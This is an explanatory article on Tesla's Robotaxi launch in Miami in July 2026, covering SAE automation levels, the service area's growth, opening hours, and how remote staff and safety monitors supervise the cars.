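# Tesla's Robotaxi launch in Miami, July 2026

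## Robotaxis and Tesla's service before Miami

On July 3, 2026, Tesla announced on X that its ride-hailing service, Robotaxi, was open in Miami. The service covered a small part of Miami-Dade County and was the company's first outside Texas and California (Alvarez, *Tesla launches Robotaxi service in Miami*, July 3, 2026).

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers and drives itself. Capitalized, Robotaxi is the name of Tesla's service, though some of the service's cars have an employee at the wheel and so are not robotaxis by this definition. Customers hail rides through an app, and each ride must begin and end inside the service area, a zone that Tesla draws on a map, also called a geofence. The cars run on a version of Full Self-Driving (FSD), the driving software that Tesla also sells to private owners, according to Reuters' *Tesla rolls out robotaxi service in Miami* (2026).

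Much of the argument about the service is about which employees, if any, are in the car. A safety driver sits in the driver's seat and can steer and brake at any moment. A safety monitor usually sits in the passenger seat, watches, and can stop the car. Tesla calls a ride with neither of them "unsupervised", though staff elsewhere may still be watching through the car's cameras.

### Who has to watch the road

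SAE International, an engineering society, sets the standard vocabulary for driving automation. Its document J3016 defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (the car drives itself everywhere). Levels 2 and 4 matter most for Tesla's service, and the quickest way to tell them apart is by who has to watch the road.

At Level 2 the car steers and controls its own speed while a human watches. *Levels of Automation*, a chart from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, summarizes Level 2 as "You drive, you monitor." SAE's own chart for the public, in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), describes the human as driving even when their feet are off the pedals and they are not steering.

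A Level 4 system does all the driving, including noticing hazards and reacting to them, and the people in the car are passengers. It drives only within limits that its maker sets, called the operational design domain, which can include places, types of road and weather. Customers see part of this domain on a map as the service area. In April 2026 the electric-car news site Electrek (2026) reported that Tesla's service still shut down in the rain, which is a problem in Houston, where it rains on more than 100 days a year.

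A Level 4 system must also handle its own failures. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee responsible for J3016, explained this to SAE International (2021) by comparing it with Level 3, where the system drives but a person must be ready to take over. If something breaks, a Level 3 car may be able to pull over by itself, but there is no guarantee that it can, for example on a bridge with no shoulder. A Level 4 car must always be able to reach a reasonably safe stop, which the standard calls a minimal risk condition, without human help.

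SAE reserves the term "automated driving system" for Levels 3 to 5, where hardware and software together do the whole driving task within set conditions, with no human watching the road. Level 2 software does not qualify, however well it drives. The industry has tried to blur this line with labels like "Level 2-Plus", which Wendling rejected. According to Wendling, a car that does everything "except sometimes it screws up" has no automated driving system, because someone has to keep paying attention.

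FSD in a private car is effectively a Level 2 system. Tesla tells owners on its support page, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, that the software can drive the car almost anywhere under their supervision. Tesla also says that the software does not make the car autonomous and that owners remain responsible for its speed and control at all times.

Tesla can present a version of the same software as driverless in a Robotaxi because of how SAE International defines the levels. Its *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) assigns a level to the feature that is switched on at a given moment, so one car can operate at different levels at different times. The level also depends on the roles that the designers gave to the human and the system, regardless of what either does in practice. A driver who ignores the road while cruise control is on still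 has the role of driver.

An owner could ride for a year without correcting FSD and the software would still be Level 2, because Tesla designed it for a person to supervise. A feature becomes Level 4 when its maker commits that nobody in the car needs to supervise it. The online glossary *Driving Automation Definitions* treats a level, together with its operating conditions, as the developer's promise to the public.

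Owners can use FSD in residential streets, in city traffic or on a highway, but they have to watch it and correct its mistakes. Tesla promises much more to passengers in an unsupervised Robotaxi, who don't have to supervise the software. It can consistently do so because it limits the service to an area it chose and can halt it when it rains. Whether the software drives well enough to go unsupervised is an empirical question, and its automation level doesn't settle it.

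Since May 28, 2026, a company that carries passengers or goods commercially in Texas without a human driver has needed authorization from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV). TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* defines an automated vehicle as one capable of Level 4 or Level 5 automation. The applicant must acknowledge, among other things, that its vehicles can obey traffic law, carry a recording device and can reach a minimal risk condition if the system fails. It must also give the state police a plan for how emergency crews should handle the vehicles. Tesla certified its Robotaxi software as Level 4 under this law, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Just Certified Its Robotaxi as Level 4 Autonomous* (2026).

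"Level 4" is therefore Tesla's own description of its cars, not an examiner's rating. The description still has some credibility because the department can restrict or revoke an authorization if the cars endanger the public.

### The first year of service

Tesla launched Robotaxi in Austin on June 22, 2025, charging riders a flat fee of $4.20. Fortune (2025) called it a test, in which a person sat in the passenger seat of each car and Tesla monitored the cars remotely. Bloomberg later wrote that Tesla had hand-picked the first riders.

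These early rides are hard to classify because a monitor sat in the passenger seat. If Tesla needed the monitor to catch the software's mistakes, then on Wendling's reasoning the car was not driving itself in SAE's sense. If the monitor was only an extra precaution, perhaps it was. Someone watching from the curb could not tell whether the monitor was needed.

Tesla began a service in the San Francisco Bay Area in late July 2025, and the law required a driver in every car, according to Built In's *Tesla Robotaxis*. Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026), its report to shareholders for the first quarter, still listed the area's status as "Safety Driver" and cited a California charter-party permit, the kind that operators of chauffeured cars hold. The service is close to a chauffeured ride in which the driver uses FSD.

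In Austin, Tesla began testing empty cars in December 2025, and in January 2026 it removed the monitors from some customer rides. Heise online's *Tesla Robotaxis Autonomous in Texas, Musk Promises Wide US Expansion 2026* (2026) reports that until then every ride in both places had a human supervisor on board. On January 28, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told investors about the first paid rides without a monitor (MarketBeat, *Tesla Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). The change reached only part of the fleet at first. On February 13, a Reuters photographer photographed a Robotaxi in Austin traffic with a monitor still in the passenger seat.

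Tesla's Austin service opened in June 2025 with monitors. January 2026 is the better date for the first customer rides without them, since Tesla's account and reporting from that month agree on it. News stories about the Miami launch give different dates for the start of unsupervised service in Austin. Reuters put it in June, and Quartz (2026) put it in June of the previous year.

Tesla expanded the service to Dallas and Houston on April 18, 2026. Axios' *Tesla launches Robotaxi service in Houston, but there's a catch* (2026) put the Houston zone at about 24 square miles of suburbs in northwest Harris County, citing the tracking group Robotaxi Tracker. Robotaxi Tracker counted only two cars there. The Dallas zone was about the same size but covered all of downtown and several areas to the north. It is unclear why Tesla started in Houston's outskirts, and the company did not answer Axios'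 questions.

Sources disagree about whether those cars had supervisors in them. Tesla told shareholders that it had launched unsupervised rides in both cities in April. Electrek's editor, Fred Lambert, wrote in *Tesla maps a tiny Robotaxi zone in Miami* that both services had opened with a supervisor in the car. Tesla's version is more credible because it comes from a formal report to investors, where a false statement would have serious consequences, and Lambert mentions the supervisors only in passing and gives no details. Still, "launched unsupervised rides" does not mean that every ride was unsupervised, so both accounts could be partly right.

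In June 2026 Tesla expanded its Austin service area to cover the whole metropolitan region. By Electrek's count, Tesla had only about 20 cars to serve the larger area, so the expansion was probably one of the year's smaller steps for riders, although it looks like the largest. This is relevant to Miami because a company can redraw a boundary quickly, and the size of a service area is a poor guide to a customer's chance of getting a car.

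### How Miami came onto the list

On an earnings call in July 2025, a few weeks after opening its service in Austin, Tesla said it would quickly expand to Florida, California, Nevada and Arizona. Bloomberg's *Tesla's Robotaxis Are Nowhere Near Musk's Outlandish Vision* (2026) quoted that call nearly a year later, when only California, of those states, had a service, and it used drivers.

In November 2025, Tesla named Miami as one of five American cities it would enter in the coming months. The count of five comes from *特斯拉Robotaxi服务进军美国迈阿密，车内无安全员* (2026), by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The other four were evidently Las Vegas, Phoenix, Dallas and Houston, which Teslarati, a site that follows Tesla closely, lists as the plan from late 2025.

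Tesla gave a firm date on January 28, 2026, in a shareholder presentation that listed seven metropolitan areas for the first half of the year: Dallas, Houston, Phoenix, Miami, Orlando, Tampa and Las Vegas. Teslarati described Orlando and Tampa as new additions. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla confirms two new Florida cities for upcoming Robotaxi expansion* also presents them as new in its headline, but its text dates all seven to November.

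Three months later, Tesla's first-quarter report no longer gave a date for Miami. It listed the city's status as "Preparations Underway", the same as for Phoenix, Orlando, Tampa and Las Vegas. Beside the table, Tesla wrote that testing and permits would let it open new markets quickly "once we are ready". It did not announce that it had dropped the target. Musk's comments on that quarter's earnings call probably explain part of the change. Electrek reported that he told investors that checking the cars were safe was what limited expansion, and that Tesla was waiting for a rewritten version of FSD.

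The first half of the year ended on June 30, so the opening on July 3 missed the January target by three days, a trivial delay. The target was also easy to come close to, because Tesla had promised to launch in a city without saying how much of it the service would cover or how many cars it would use, so a small service area and a few cars would be enough.

Of the other cities on the January list, Dallas and Houston got service on time. Orlando and Tampa got it on July 21, three weeks late. Around then, Tesla reported that Robotaxi was live in seven major metropolitan areas, including the Bay Area, where the service uses safety drivers. Service had not opened in Phoenix or Las Vegas by early December.

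## The announcement and the area served

Tesla announced its Miami service on X in two lines, "¿Qué lo que Miami?" (roughly "What's up, Miami?" in Caribbean Spanish) and "Robotaxi now available in Miami." Tesla didn't publish an accompanying blog post, as Alvarez noted, so outsiders had to piece together the details from a map Tesla shared, its support page and videos by the first riders.

Tesla's support page now listed limited areas of Miami alongside those of Austin, Dallas and Houston, according to Pulse 2.0, a business news site. The cars were Model Ys, and riders could not sit in the driver's seat. A customer enters a destination within the area shown in the app, then sees an estimated fare and waiting time before confirming. The car waits at the pickup point for seven minutes, after which Tesla may cancel the ride, according to the support page.

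"Available" therefore meant that a member of the public with the app could request a ride if the trip started and ended inside the area and the service was open at that hour. People could do so almost at once. Engadget's *Tesla expands robotaxi service to small section of Miami* mentions videos on X of customers already riding. The videos show that Tesla had launched a service as well as setting a geofence, although Electrek had described the Miami map as "A geofence, not a launch".

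### The first expansion outside Texas

Some news outlets, including The News International in *Tesla launches 'Robotaxi' Service in Miami, expanding beyond Texas* (2026), described the Miami launch as Tesla's first robotaxi expansion beyond Texas. Quartz instead described it as "outside Texas and California", and Refresh Miami, a local technology news site, counted Florida as the third state.

Quartz and Refresh Miami are right about the service, which already ran in the Bay Area. The News International's version is correct only for cars without a human driver, since every car in the Bay Area had one. Kothari noted in *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* that the Bay Area cars still had human drivers in November.

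Miami was the first place outside Texas where Tesla carried customers with no employee in the car. On the day of the launch, Alvarez wrote that Tesla had not said whether a monitor would ride along. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, confirmed on X that no monitor was in the car, according to CleanTechnica's *How Many Tesla Robotaxis Are In Miami?* (2026).

Later counts of Tesla's cities also differ on whether they include the Bay Area. On November 3, after Tesla opened in Fort Worth, 闫 (2026), in *特斯拉无人驾驶网约车服务已在美国8个城市运营*, reported that the service ran in eight cities in Texas, Florida and California. Only seven were in Texas and Florida, so the eighth must be the Bay Area. Tesla opened in San Antonio on November 9. Reports later that month also listed eight cities, all with round-the-clock service, but none in California.

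### The first map

Reporters who looked at Tesla's map agreed that the service area lay west of downtown Miami. It included West Miami and Fontainebleau and stretched toward Doral and Sweetwater, with a corner of Coral Gables in the southeast. Tesla left out downtown and Miami Beach.

West Miami, Doral, Sweetwater and Coral Gables are separate cities, so much of the first service area was outside the city of Miami. Tesla's post used "Miami" to mean the metropolitan area. The service did not cover downtown or the beach hotels. Engadget compared this with Houston, where Tesla had also started outside the busy center.

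The boundaries are less clear. Electrek gave the Palmetto Expressway (State Road 826) as the rough northern edge and US 41, the Tamiami Trail, as the southern one, but neither can be quite right. Near Doral, the Palmetto runs north to south, with Doral, Fontainebleau and Sweetwater to its west and West Miami to its east, so an area that includes all four has to cross it. The city of West Miami is just south of US 41, so a zone that stopped at that road would exclude the city that every report puts in the middle of the service area.

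*Tesla expands Robotaxi Service to Miami, users share their first impressions*, a blog post from the Tesla accessories seller EVANNEX, says US 41 runs through the southern part of the zone, which fits better. It also reports that two YouTubers called a car from the Biltmore Hotel in Coral Gables, more than a mile south of US 41. Refresh Miami also lists parts of State Road 972 (Coral Way), which is south of US 41 too. The two big roads are best treated as landmarks inside or beside the area.

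Estimates of its size also vary. CleanTechnica, Refresh Miami and Teslarati all give 10 to 14 square miles, while EVANNEX gives a rough estimate of 10 to 20. None of them attributes a figure to Tesla, and the wide ranges suggest that people estimated the area from an image of a map. The narrower range is the better one to use, though the three outlets that give it may have taken it from the same source, which would make their agreement weaker evidence. An area of 12 square miles is the size of a square about three and a half miles on each side.

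### The airport and the highways

Reports disagree on whether the service area included Miami International Airport. Alvarez and Refresh Miami put it inside the area, and Refresh Miami wrote that the first area gave priority to busy routes linked to the airport. Electrek and Quartz wrote that the area had no airport.

Fewer of these reports are independent than it seems. Quartz cited Electrek, so the two count as one source. Refresh Miami credited its list of places and roads to Reuters, but the version of the Reuters launch story carried by the Vietnamese newspaper Tuoi Tre doesn't mention the airport, the roads or the size of the area. Reuters may have published a longer version. Refresh Miami also made at least one clear mistake in the same article. It listed San Antonio among the cities where Tesla had already launched, but Tesla didn't launch there until four months later.

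The remaining conflict is between Alvarez and Electrek, which both relied on the same kind of map. Alvarez qualified the claim with "at least based on our read of the geofence map". Electrek gave no such qualification, but its account of the boundaries is unreliable, as the position of West Miami shows. The conflict is unresolved, and both could be partly right if the line on the map enclosed some of the airport's land but the app did not offer pickups at the terminals. The county controls the airport, so Tesla's map alone would not settle whether its cars could collect passengers there.

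Refresh Miami also wrote that Tesla's cars were "reportedly" using highways in the Miami zone. If that means expressways, it is doubtful. In September, Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour* that a rider's short trip had taken 70 minutes because the Cybercab still could not use highways. This doesn't prove anything about Model Ys in Miami, but Austin was Tesla's oldest market, and it would be odd for the company to allow expressway driving in its newest one first.

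The disagreement may come down to the meaning of "highway." US 41 is officially a federal highway, but in this part of Miami it is a city street with traffic lights. A car driving on it could therefore be described as "using the highways" without using an expressway. The Palmetto is the only expressway among the roads that Refresh Miami named, and a car can cross under it without driving on it.

### How the area grew

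Tesla enlarged the Miami area at least once before mid-November and then nearly doubled it. EVwire, the trade site that Alvarez writes for, reported on November 16 that the area had grown to about 50 square miles and reached Biscayne Bay. DoNews' *特斯拉扩大迈阿密Robotaxi服务范围至152.8平方公里* (2026) reported an expansion from 80.3 to 152.8 square kilometers (31 to 59 square miles). According to the article, the additions included downtown, Brickell (the financial district just south of it) and Biscayne Bay, but Miami Beach was still excluded.

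DoNews, a Chinese technology site, labels the item as AI-generated, so its figures call for some caution, but they probably weren't invented. Both figures convert to whole numbers of square miles, which suggests they came from an American report, and the increase from 31 to 59 square miles fits EVwire's "nearly doubling". The two sources differ by nine square miles on the size of the expanded area, so the safest description is 50 to 59 square miles.

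Miami-Dade County has about 1,900 square miles of land, according to the Census Bureau. The area's share of it has grown as follows.

| Date in 2026 | Service area, square miles | Share of the county's land | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 3 | 10–14 | 0.5–0.7% | Teslarati, CleanTechnica, Refresh Miami |
| Before the November expansion | 31 | 1.6% | DoNews |
| After the November expansion | about 50 | 2.6% | EVwire |
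| After the November expansion | 59 | 3.1% | DoNews |

It is unclear when Tesla's service area reached 31 square miles. From July to November, the area grew to between 3.5 and 6 times its original size, depending on the estimates used.

These percentages understate the service's reach for residents, because much of western Miami-Dade is Everglades, where taxis aren't needed. If only a quarter of the county's land counted, the launch area would have covered 2 or 3 percent of that land, and the November area 11 to 12 percent. That is still a small share, but a resident would have a fair chance of living near the service area.

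Riders gained more from the November expansion than the increase in area alone would suggest, because both ends of a trip have to be inside the service area. The number of pairs of places it connects grows roughly with the square of its size, so going from 31 to 59 square miles multiplied the possible pairs by about 3.6. The expansion also added downtown and Brickell, where many of the county's trips start or finish. From mid-November, a resident of West Miami could take a Robotaxi to work downtown, not just to another western suburb as in July.

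Even so, 59 square miles is well below the 150 reported for Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, in Premier Guide Miami's *Waymo Expands Fully Autonomous Ride-Hailing Service Across Miami, Covering 150 Square Miles*.

Tesla also started with small service areas when it opened in Orlando and Tampa on July 21, according to EVANNEX's *Tesla adds Tampa and Orlando to its Robotaxi Service locations in Florida*. EVANNEX presented this as caution, with Tesla adding territory as its software learned the local roads and traffic. By November, Orlando's area was about 26 square miles and Tampa's about 24, both smaller than Miami's.

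Tesla may have started small in Miami out of caution, but it expanded much faster in San Antonio. Service there opened on November 9 and within a month covered about 274 square miles, more than four times Miami's service area after four months of growth. Tesla may have trusted its software more by then. It had also been running cars in Texas for much longer, and San Antonio's roads may resemble Austin's more than Miami's do.

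### Opening hours

Robotaxi's operating hours in Miami changed several times. At launch, Tesla's support page listed the hours for the whole service as 6 a.m. to 2 a.m. Central Time, which would be 7 a.m. to 3 a.m. Eastern Time in Miami. Alvarez took the use of Central Time to mean that Tesla had not yet updated the page.

*特斯拉Robotaxi下月冲24小时* (小编聊科技, 2026), a post on a self-published account on the Chinese portal ifeng, reported that Tesla began closing the service earlier, at 10 p.m., about a month later. The post is weak evidence by itself, but *自駕的士丨特斯拉Robotaxi下月或實現全天候運營* (Hong Kong Economic Journal, 2026) also gave the hours as 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. in early September and named Miami among the cities. The change cut service by four hours a night, including the hours when people leave bars and most want someone else to drive.

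Elluswamy told a user on X on September 4 that 24-hour service would come in about a month, once Tesla had integrated the next piece of version 15 of its driving software. Musk explained the delay on October 3, when he announced that Austin's service would stay open until 11 p.m. He wrote that the main problem was pets that are hard to see at night, such as grey kittens on grey tarmac. Potter, in *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night*, pointed out that cameras need light and contrast to distinguish an animal from the road. Musk was talking about Austin, but his explanation presumably holds for Miami too, since the cars there also depend on cameras.

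By November 1 the service was again open until 2 a.m. in seven cities, according to *特斯拉无人驾驶网约车美国7城运营至凌晨2点* (奇闻风向标, 2026). DoNews dates 24-hour service in eight cities to November 12. Elluswamy had estimated "about a month", but it took ten weeks, a modest delay by the standards of Tesla's forecasts. For people who need a ride at 4 a.m., 24-hour service was a bigger change than the new map four days later.

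### What a rider can learn from the map

Tesla will refuse a trip that starts or ends outside the boundary on the map, and a trip inside it is possible but not guaranteed.

The clearest example is in Houston, where Tesla expanded its service area on October 26 into the shape of a rocket, reaching from the northwestern suburbs to downtown and Bellaire. Tesla announced the change with "Houston, we have liftoff." In *Tesla's rocket-shaped Robotaxi map in Houston is partly 'fake'*, Lambert (2026) reported that Ethan McKanna, who created the site Robotaxi Tracker and worked at Tesla that summer, dropped a pickup pin downtown, well inside the published boundary, and the app showed the location as unavailable. For another trip, it quoted him a ride of about 40 minutes to go two blocks.

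McKanna added that companies with driverless cars often publish maps that are "kind of fake", since they don't serve every street inside the line. He said Houston's was the worst he had seen. Tesla's Miami map may not be as bad, since it wasn't drawn to look like a rocket, as Houston's was. Still, a car won't necessarily stop at the airport or a Brickell hotel just because it is inside the line.

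A rider also can't tell from the map which route the car will take. The passenger in Austin who spent 70 minutes on what should have been a 10-minute trip began and ended it inside Tesla's service area. If a car has to avoid expressways, the drive between two places that are close together on the map can be long, and this gets worse as the area grows and trips get longer. It would hardly have mattered in the first Miami area, which was only a few miles across, but it could matter now that the area runs from the western suburbs to the bay.

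Weather can also close the service. The two YouTubers at the Biltmore had their ride canceled twice, and EVANNEX attributed one cancellation to a lightning storm. Thunderstorms are common on summer afternoons in Miami, so this limits a service that opened in July. However, the same riders found that their car coped with puddles and mildly flooded streets.

Tesla did not disclose how many cars it had in Miami. If it enlarged the service area without adding any, existing customers may now wait longer because the nearest car may be farther away.

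## What riding without supervision means

Tesla uses "unsupervised" to mean only that no employee is supervising from inside the car. How employees elsewhere supervise the ride determines what they could do in an emergency.

### Six kinds of supervision

A company can put an employee in the driver's seat or the passenger seat, or have one follow in a second car. It can also have staff in an office watch the cameras constantly, help only when the car sends a request, or drive the car over a mobile connection.

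| Arrangement | What the employee can do | How fast | If the connection fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | Steer, brake and accelerate | As fast as any alert driver | Nothing changes |
| Safety monitor | Stop the car, but usually not steer it | Nearly as fast, for stopping only | Nothing changes |
| Following car | See trouble and walk up to the car; perhaps stop it remotely | A minute or so to reach it on foot | The employee can still see the car |
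| Continuous remote watching | Notice a problem and send a command | Reaction time plus the delay on the link | The employee sees nothing |
| Remote assistance on request | Answer the car's question or suggest a path | Seconds or longer | The software carries on alone or stops |
| Remote driving | Steer, brake and accelerate from a screen | Reaction time plus the delay on the link | Nobody is driving until the software brakes or takes over |

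Companies can combine these. Some of Tesla's Austin cars had a monitor on board and a remote driver on call.

Remote supervisors face a delay because video takes time to reach them and their commands take time to reach the car. In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies about their remote staff. The companies reported average one-way delays from 100 milliseconds to at least 300, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by his office. Tesla and the truck company Aurora gave no figure. Markey's staff cited research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds is enough to make remote driving dangerous. In that time a car travels about 18 feet at 40 mph but only about 4 feet at 10 mph, so remote driving is much less risky at parking-lot speeds.

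A dropped connection is also worst for remote driving, because the remote driver can no longer steer, while in the other remote arrangements the software is still driving. Aurora told Markey that if a remote worker did not respond, its truck would do something safe by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. Nuro, another self-driving company, wrote that its vehicles come to a safe state if they lose all connectivity. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published both letters.

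Companies that offer only remote assistance stress that the software decides whether to take a remote worker's advice, but bad advice can still do harm. Markey's staff pointed to a federal investigation that found a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on wrong information from a remote worker.

### Who was in the cars

The news site The Information was the first to notice Elluswamy's statement that the Miami cars had no monitor, according to The Next Web's *Tesla brings its Robotaxi to Miami, and drops the safety monitor*. Elluswamy runs the team that writes the software, so he had an interest in the claim. But any customer could have disproved it by filming a monitor in the car, and the early riders' videos that Engadget described support it. *Tesla Unsupervised Robotaxi Miami Field Report*, from the self-driving vehicle newsletter The Road to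 Autonomy, also describes the service as unsupervised, based on almost a dozen rides over two days.

Even Alvarez, who wrote on launch day that Tesla had not yet said, thought that the wording of its FAQ pointed to unsupervised rides.

The Next Web called Miami the first city where Tesla had run without monitors from the start. That is probably wrong, because there is strong evidence that Dallas and Houston opened without them in April. Tesla announced those services with videos of cars in both cities with nobody in the front seats, according to Business Recorder's *Tesla expands robotaxi service to Dallas, Houston* (2026). Two days later, Alvarez (2026) reported in *Tesla rolls out robotaxi service in Dallas and Houston, without safety operators* that videos confirmed the empty seats. The local station FOX 4 also called the service fully unsupervised in *Tesla Robotaxi launches in Dallas*,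 though it may have been repeating Tesla's description.

Electrek made the opposite claim on July 3, but it seems to have started as a guess. On the day of the Texas launches, *Tesla launches ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston and Dallas with tiny geofences* said that Tesla had not disclosed whether the rides had supervisors, and that the cars "likely" had monitors. Between those two reports, Electrek (2026) made a different complaint, that Tesla's unsupervised rides were often "just being supervised from outside the car", and described the Dallas and Houston launches as something similar.

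Tesla could have chosen its videos selectively, but the tracking site Alvarez cited showed only about one active car in each city, so a handful of rides would have covered most of the fleet. Dallas and Houston almost certainly opened without monitors, which makes Miami the third city to do so.

Austin had a mix of cars with and without safety monitors for much longer. Tesla began running "a few" cars there without monitors on January 22, 2026, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026), and Elluswamy wrote that their share would rise over time, according to InsideEVs. Three months later Axios reported that only about a dozen of the more than 40 Austin cars were fully driverless. Until the June expansion, the unsupervised cars had to stay in a small part of South Austin, according to Quartz (2026).

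Tesla's second-quarter shareholder report, which gives the company's official position in July, listed Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa as unsupervised and the Bay Area as having a safety driver, according to *Tesla Robotaxi passes 2.4 million paid miles* (Juurikas, 2026). The "unsupervised" label doesn't rule out monitors in some cars, since Tesla had also applied it to Austin while most of the cars there had an employee in them.

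News stories in November tended to call the whole network driverless, and at least one included the Bay Area, so they are poor evidence that cars in newer cities such as Fort Worth and San Antonio are driverless. It is unclear whether any cars in Austin still carry safety monitors.

### Following cars

Soon after the first rides without monitors in Austin, videos appeared that seemed to show Tesla employees following the cars. An update to Electrek's *Tesla starts Robotaxi rides without safety monitor in Austin* described black Teslas with monitors inside trailing the Robotaxis, and concluded that Tesla had only moved the monitors to a different vehicle. Electrek's *Waymo is now in Miami, now takes driverless rides in 6 cities* says only that this "seems" to have happened. InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Promised Self-Driving Cars For Years* likewise says only that a chase car appeared to follow in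 one rider's video.

Tesla probably did use following cars for at least some of those first rides, but it is much less clear how many cars it followed or for how long. A monitor in the passenger seat can stop the car at once, but one riding fifty feet behind would need some kind of remote control, and nobody has shown that the followers had it. Without it, they could keep other traffic back, help the passenger after a crash and collect a stuck car, but they could do little to prevent a collision.

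There is no sign that Tesla had cars follow its Robotaxis in Miami. The Road to Autonomy counted the Robotaxis by the license plates in the app, timed one stop to the second and noted an ambulance approaching from behind. It would probably have mentioned a Tesla that trailed its riders all weekend. But its account covers only the first days of the service and can't show what Tesla did on other rides or in later months.

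### Tesla's remote staff

Tesla's fullest account of its remote staff is the letter it sent to Markey on March 26, 2026. The company wrote that its software is designed to drive safely without remote help, and that staff step in only when the car or a rider requests help. They wait for requests in a queue and can't connect to a car at will, because internal software assigns the connections. All are Tesla employees in Austin or Palo Alto, California, and must have held a US driver's license for at least three years.

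Once connected, an employee can talk to the rider, send the car guidance or change its path. They can unlock the doors, restart a system, change the destination, or move the car a short distance forward or backward. They can also drive the car remotely to get it out of a bad position without waiting for someone to fetch it. Tesla described remote driving as a rare last resort, which an employee can start only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less and which the system caps at 10 mph.

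The system checks the quality of the connection before it accepts any command. Tesla did not explain what the car does if the connection fails while an employee is steering.

Tesla also left several of Markey's questions unanswered. He had asked how often remote staff help the cars and how long the delay is, and had requested the company's internal rules, including how many cars each employee handles. All seven companies declined to reveal how often their staff intervene. Markey's office found Tesla's silence especially concerning because Tesla lets its remote staff drive the cars. This seems right, since a company whose staff only give advice has less to explain.

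Tesla also did not answer Markey's question about crashes involving remote staff. There had been two by then. In July 2025, an Austin car would not move forward, and its monitor asked for help. A remote employee took over, turned left, and drove it over a curb and into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another remote employee drove an Austin car into a construction barricade at 9 mph. Both cars had a monitor aboard and no passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. The public learned of the remote drivers only in May, when Tesla stopped redacting the descriptions in its crash reports to NHTSA.

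A third crash followed that month in Houston, where a remote employee drove a Model Y into a tree stump at 2 mph. Tesla's report on the crash was the first of its 22 reports on automated driving to list the operator as "Remote", according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026). Companies don't file crash reports about remote interventions that go well, so every intervention in the reports ended in a collision, as Electrek observed, however well the staff drive overall. The three crashes show that Tesla employees do drive the cars remotely and sometimes crash them, but not how often this happens.

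Waymo's remote staff, by contrast, advise the cars but don't drive them, and about 70 are on duty for some 3,000 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). That is more than 40 cars per person, too many for anyone to watch continuously.

The same arithmetic can't settle the question for Tesla. The Road to Autonomy believed that only two cars were running in Miami on launch day, so one person per car would have been a small expense. Electrek has reported that Tesla staff remotely supervise all of the Austin cars, and has pointed to a photograph of Tesla's control room with steering wheels in the background. The steering wheels are consistent with Tesla's letter to Markey, in which the company admits to remote driving. Constant supervision is harder to reconcile with the letter's description of staff who wait for requests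 in a queue. The letter deserves more weight on that point because it is a specific, signed answer to a senator, but it describes only the remote assistance staff, and Tesla could have other employees who watch the cars. The letter is also loosely worded in places. For example, Tesla wrote that its Austin service had been "fully autonomous" since June 2025, when every car had a human monitor.

On July 1, 2025, a little over a week after the Austin launch, federal regulators at NHTSA wrote to Tesla with questions about its fleet and its use of remote staff, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Auto Safety Regulator Sought Tesla Robotaxi Ride Last Month* (2025).

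### Does an empty driver's seat mean that the car drives itself?

Tesla's letter to Markey shows that someone outside the car could be driving it, so the absence of an employee in the car doesn't prove that the car is driving itself. How much this matters depends on what the remote staff do, and two cases help to clarify it.

The first is a stalled car that staff move remotely, as in Houston. The Model Y had stopped on a dead-end residential road and needed help to get out. An employee guided it onto a grassy slope, kept going and hit the stump. The employee, rather than the car's software, was driving for those few yards.

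That doesn't show a person had been driving beforehand. According to Tesla, the car drove itself to the dead end and stopped there. A Level 4 system only has to reach a reasonably safe stop without human help, and what happens after that is recovery. If a tow-truck driver had backed the car out, that wouldn't have meant the car had never driven itself.

Whether the service is really driverless depends on how often remote drivers have to rescue its cars. If they do so once in a thousand rides, it is still a driverless service, but if they do so on every third ride, it would be fairer to say that software and remote drivers share the work. The Houston car needed rescuing about a month after a launch with only a few cars, which isn't encouraging, but one incident isn't enough to estimate a rate.

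The second case is a car that an employee watches for the whole ride and never touches. The software does all of the steering and braking, so in the everyday sense the car drives itself. Its SAE level depends on the watcher's role, as it did with the monitors in Austin: the ride is supervised if Tesla relies on the watcher to catch mistakes, and can be Level 4 if it doesn't. The two rides would look identical, even from the control room. (Who counts as the driver in law is a separate question.)

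One way to tell whether the watcher is supervising the car or is only an extra precaution is to ask whether Tesla would let the car keep driving with nobody watching. If the car stops when it loses its connection, that is weaker evidence of supervision than it seems, because a company might want this only so that passengers can always reach someone.

A remote watcher could also do only a limited amount to help. If the link takes 0.2 seconds each way and the watcher needs one second to react, a car going 35 mph would travel about 70 feet before any command reached it. Tesla also says staff can't take the controls of a car going faster than 2 mph, so they could help a car hesitating at a junction but couldn't stop one about to hit a cyclist.

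The inference is faulty, but its conclusion is mostly right. If Tesla described its system accurately and the Miami cars work the same way, a Robotaxi at normal speed on a Miami street was driving itself, because no person could have been driving it. It is less certain that the car could have completed its rides without human help.

### What Tesla has not disclosed about Miami

The Road to Autonomy's rides show how much a passenger can't find out. At the start of nearly every ride, the car displayed an error and told the riders to contact support. An employee then had to get the ride started, though not by driving the car.

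On another occasion, a piece of bark fell in front of the car in a parking lot. The car waited for four minutes and 45 seconds, then drove over it. The writers reported that no remote takeover was needed. They may be right, but they could not have known what Tesla's remote employees were doing. The software might have classified the bark as harmless, an employee might have told it so, or an employee might have used the nudge command.

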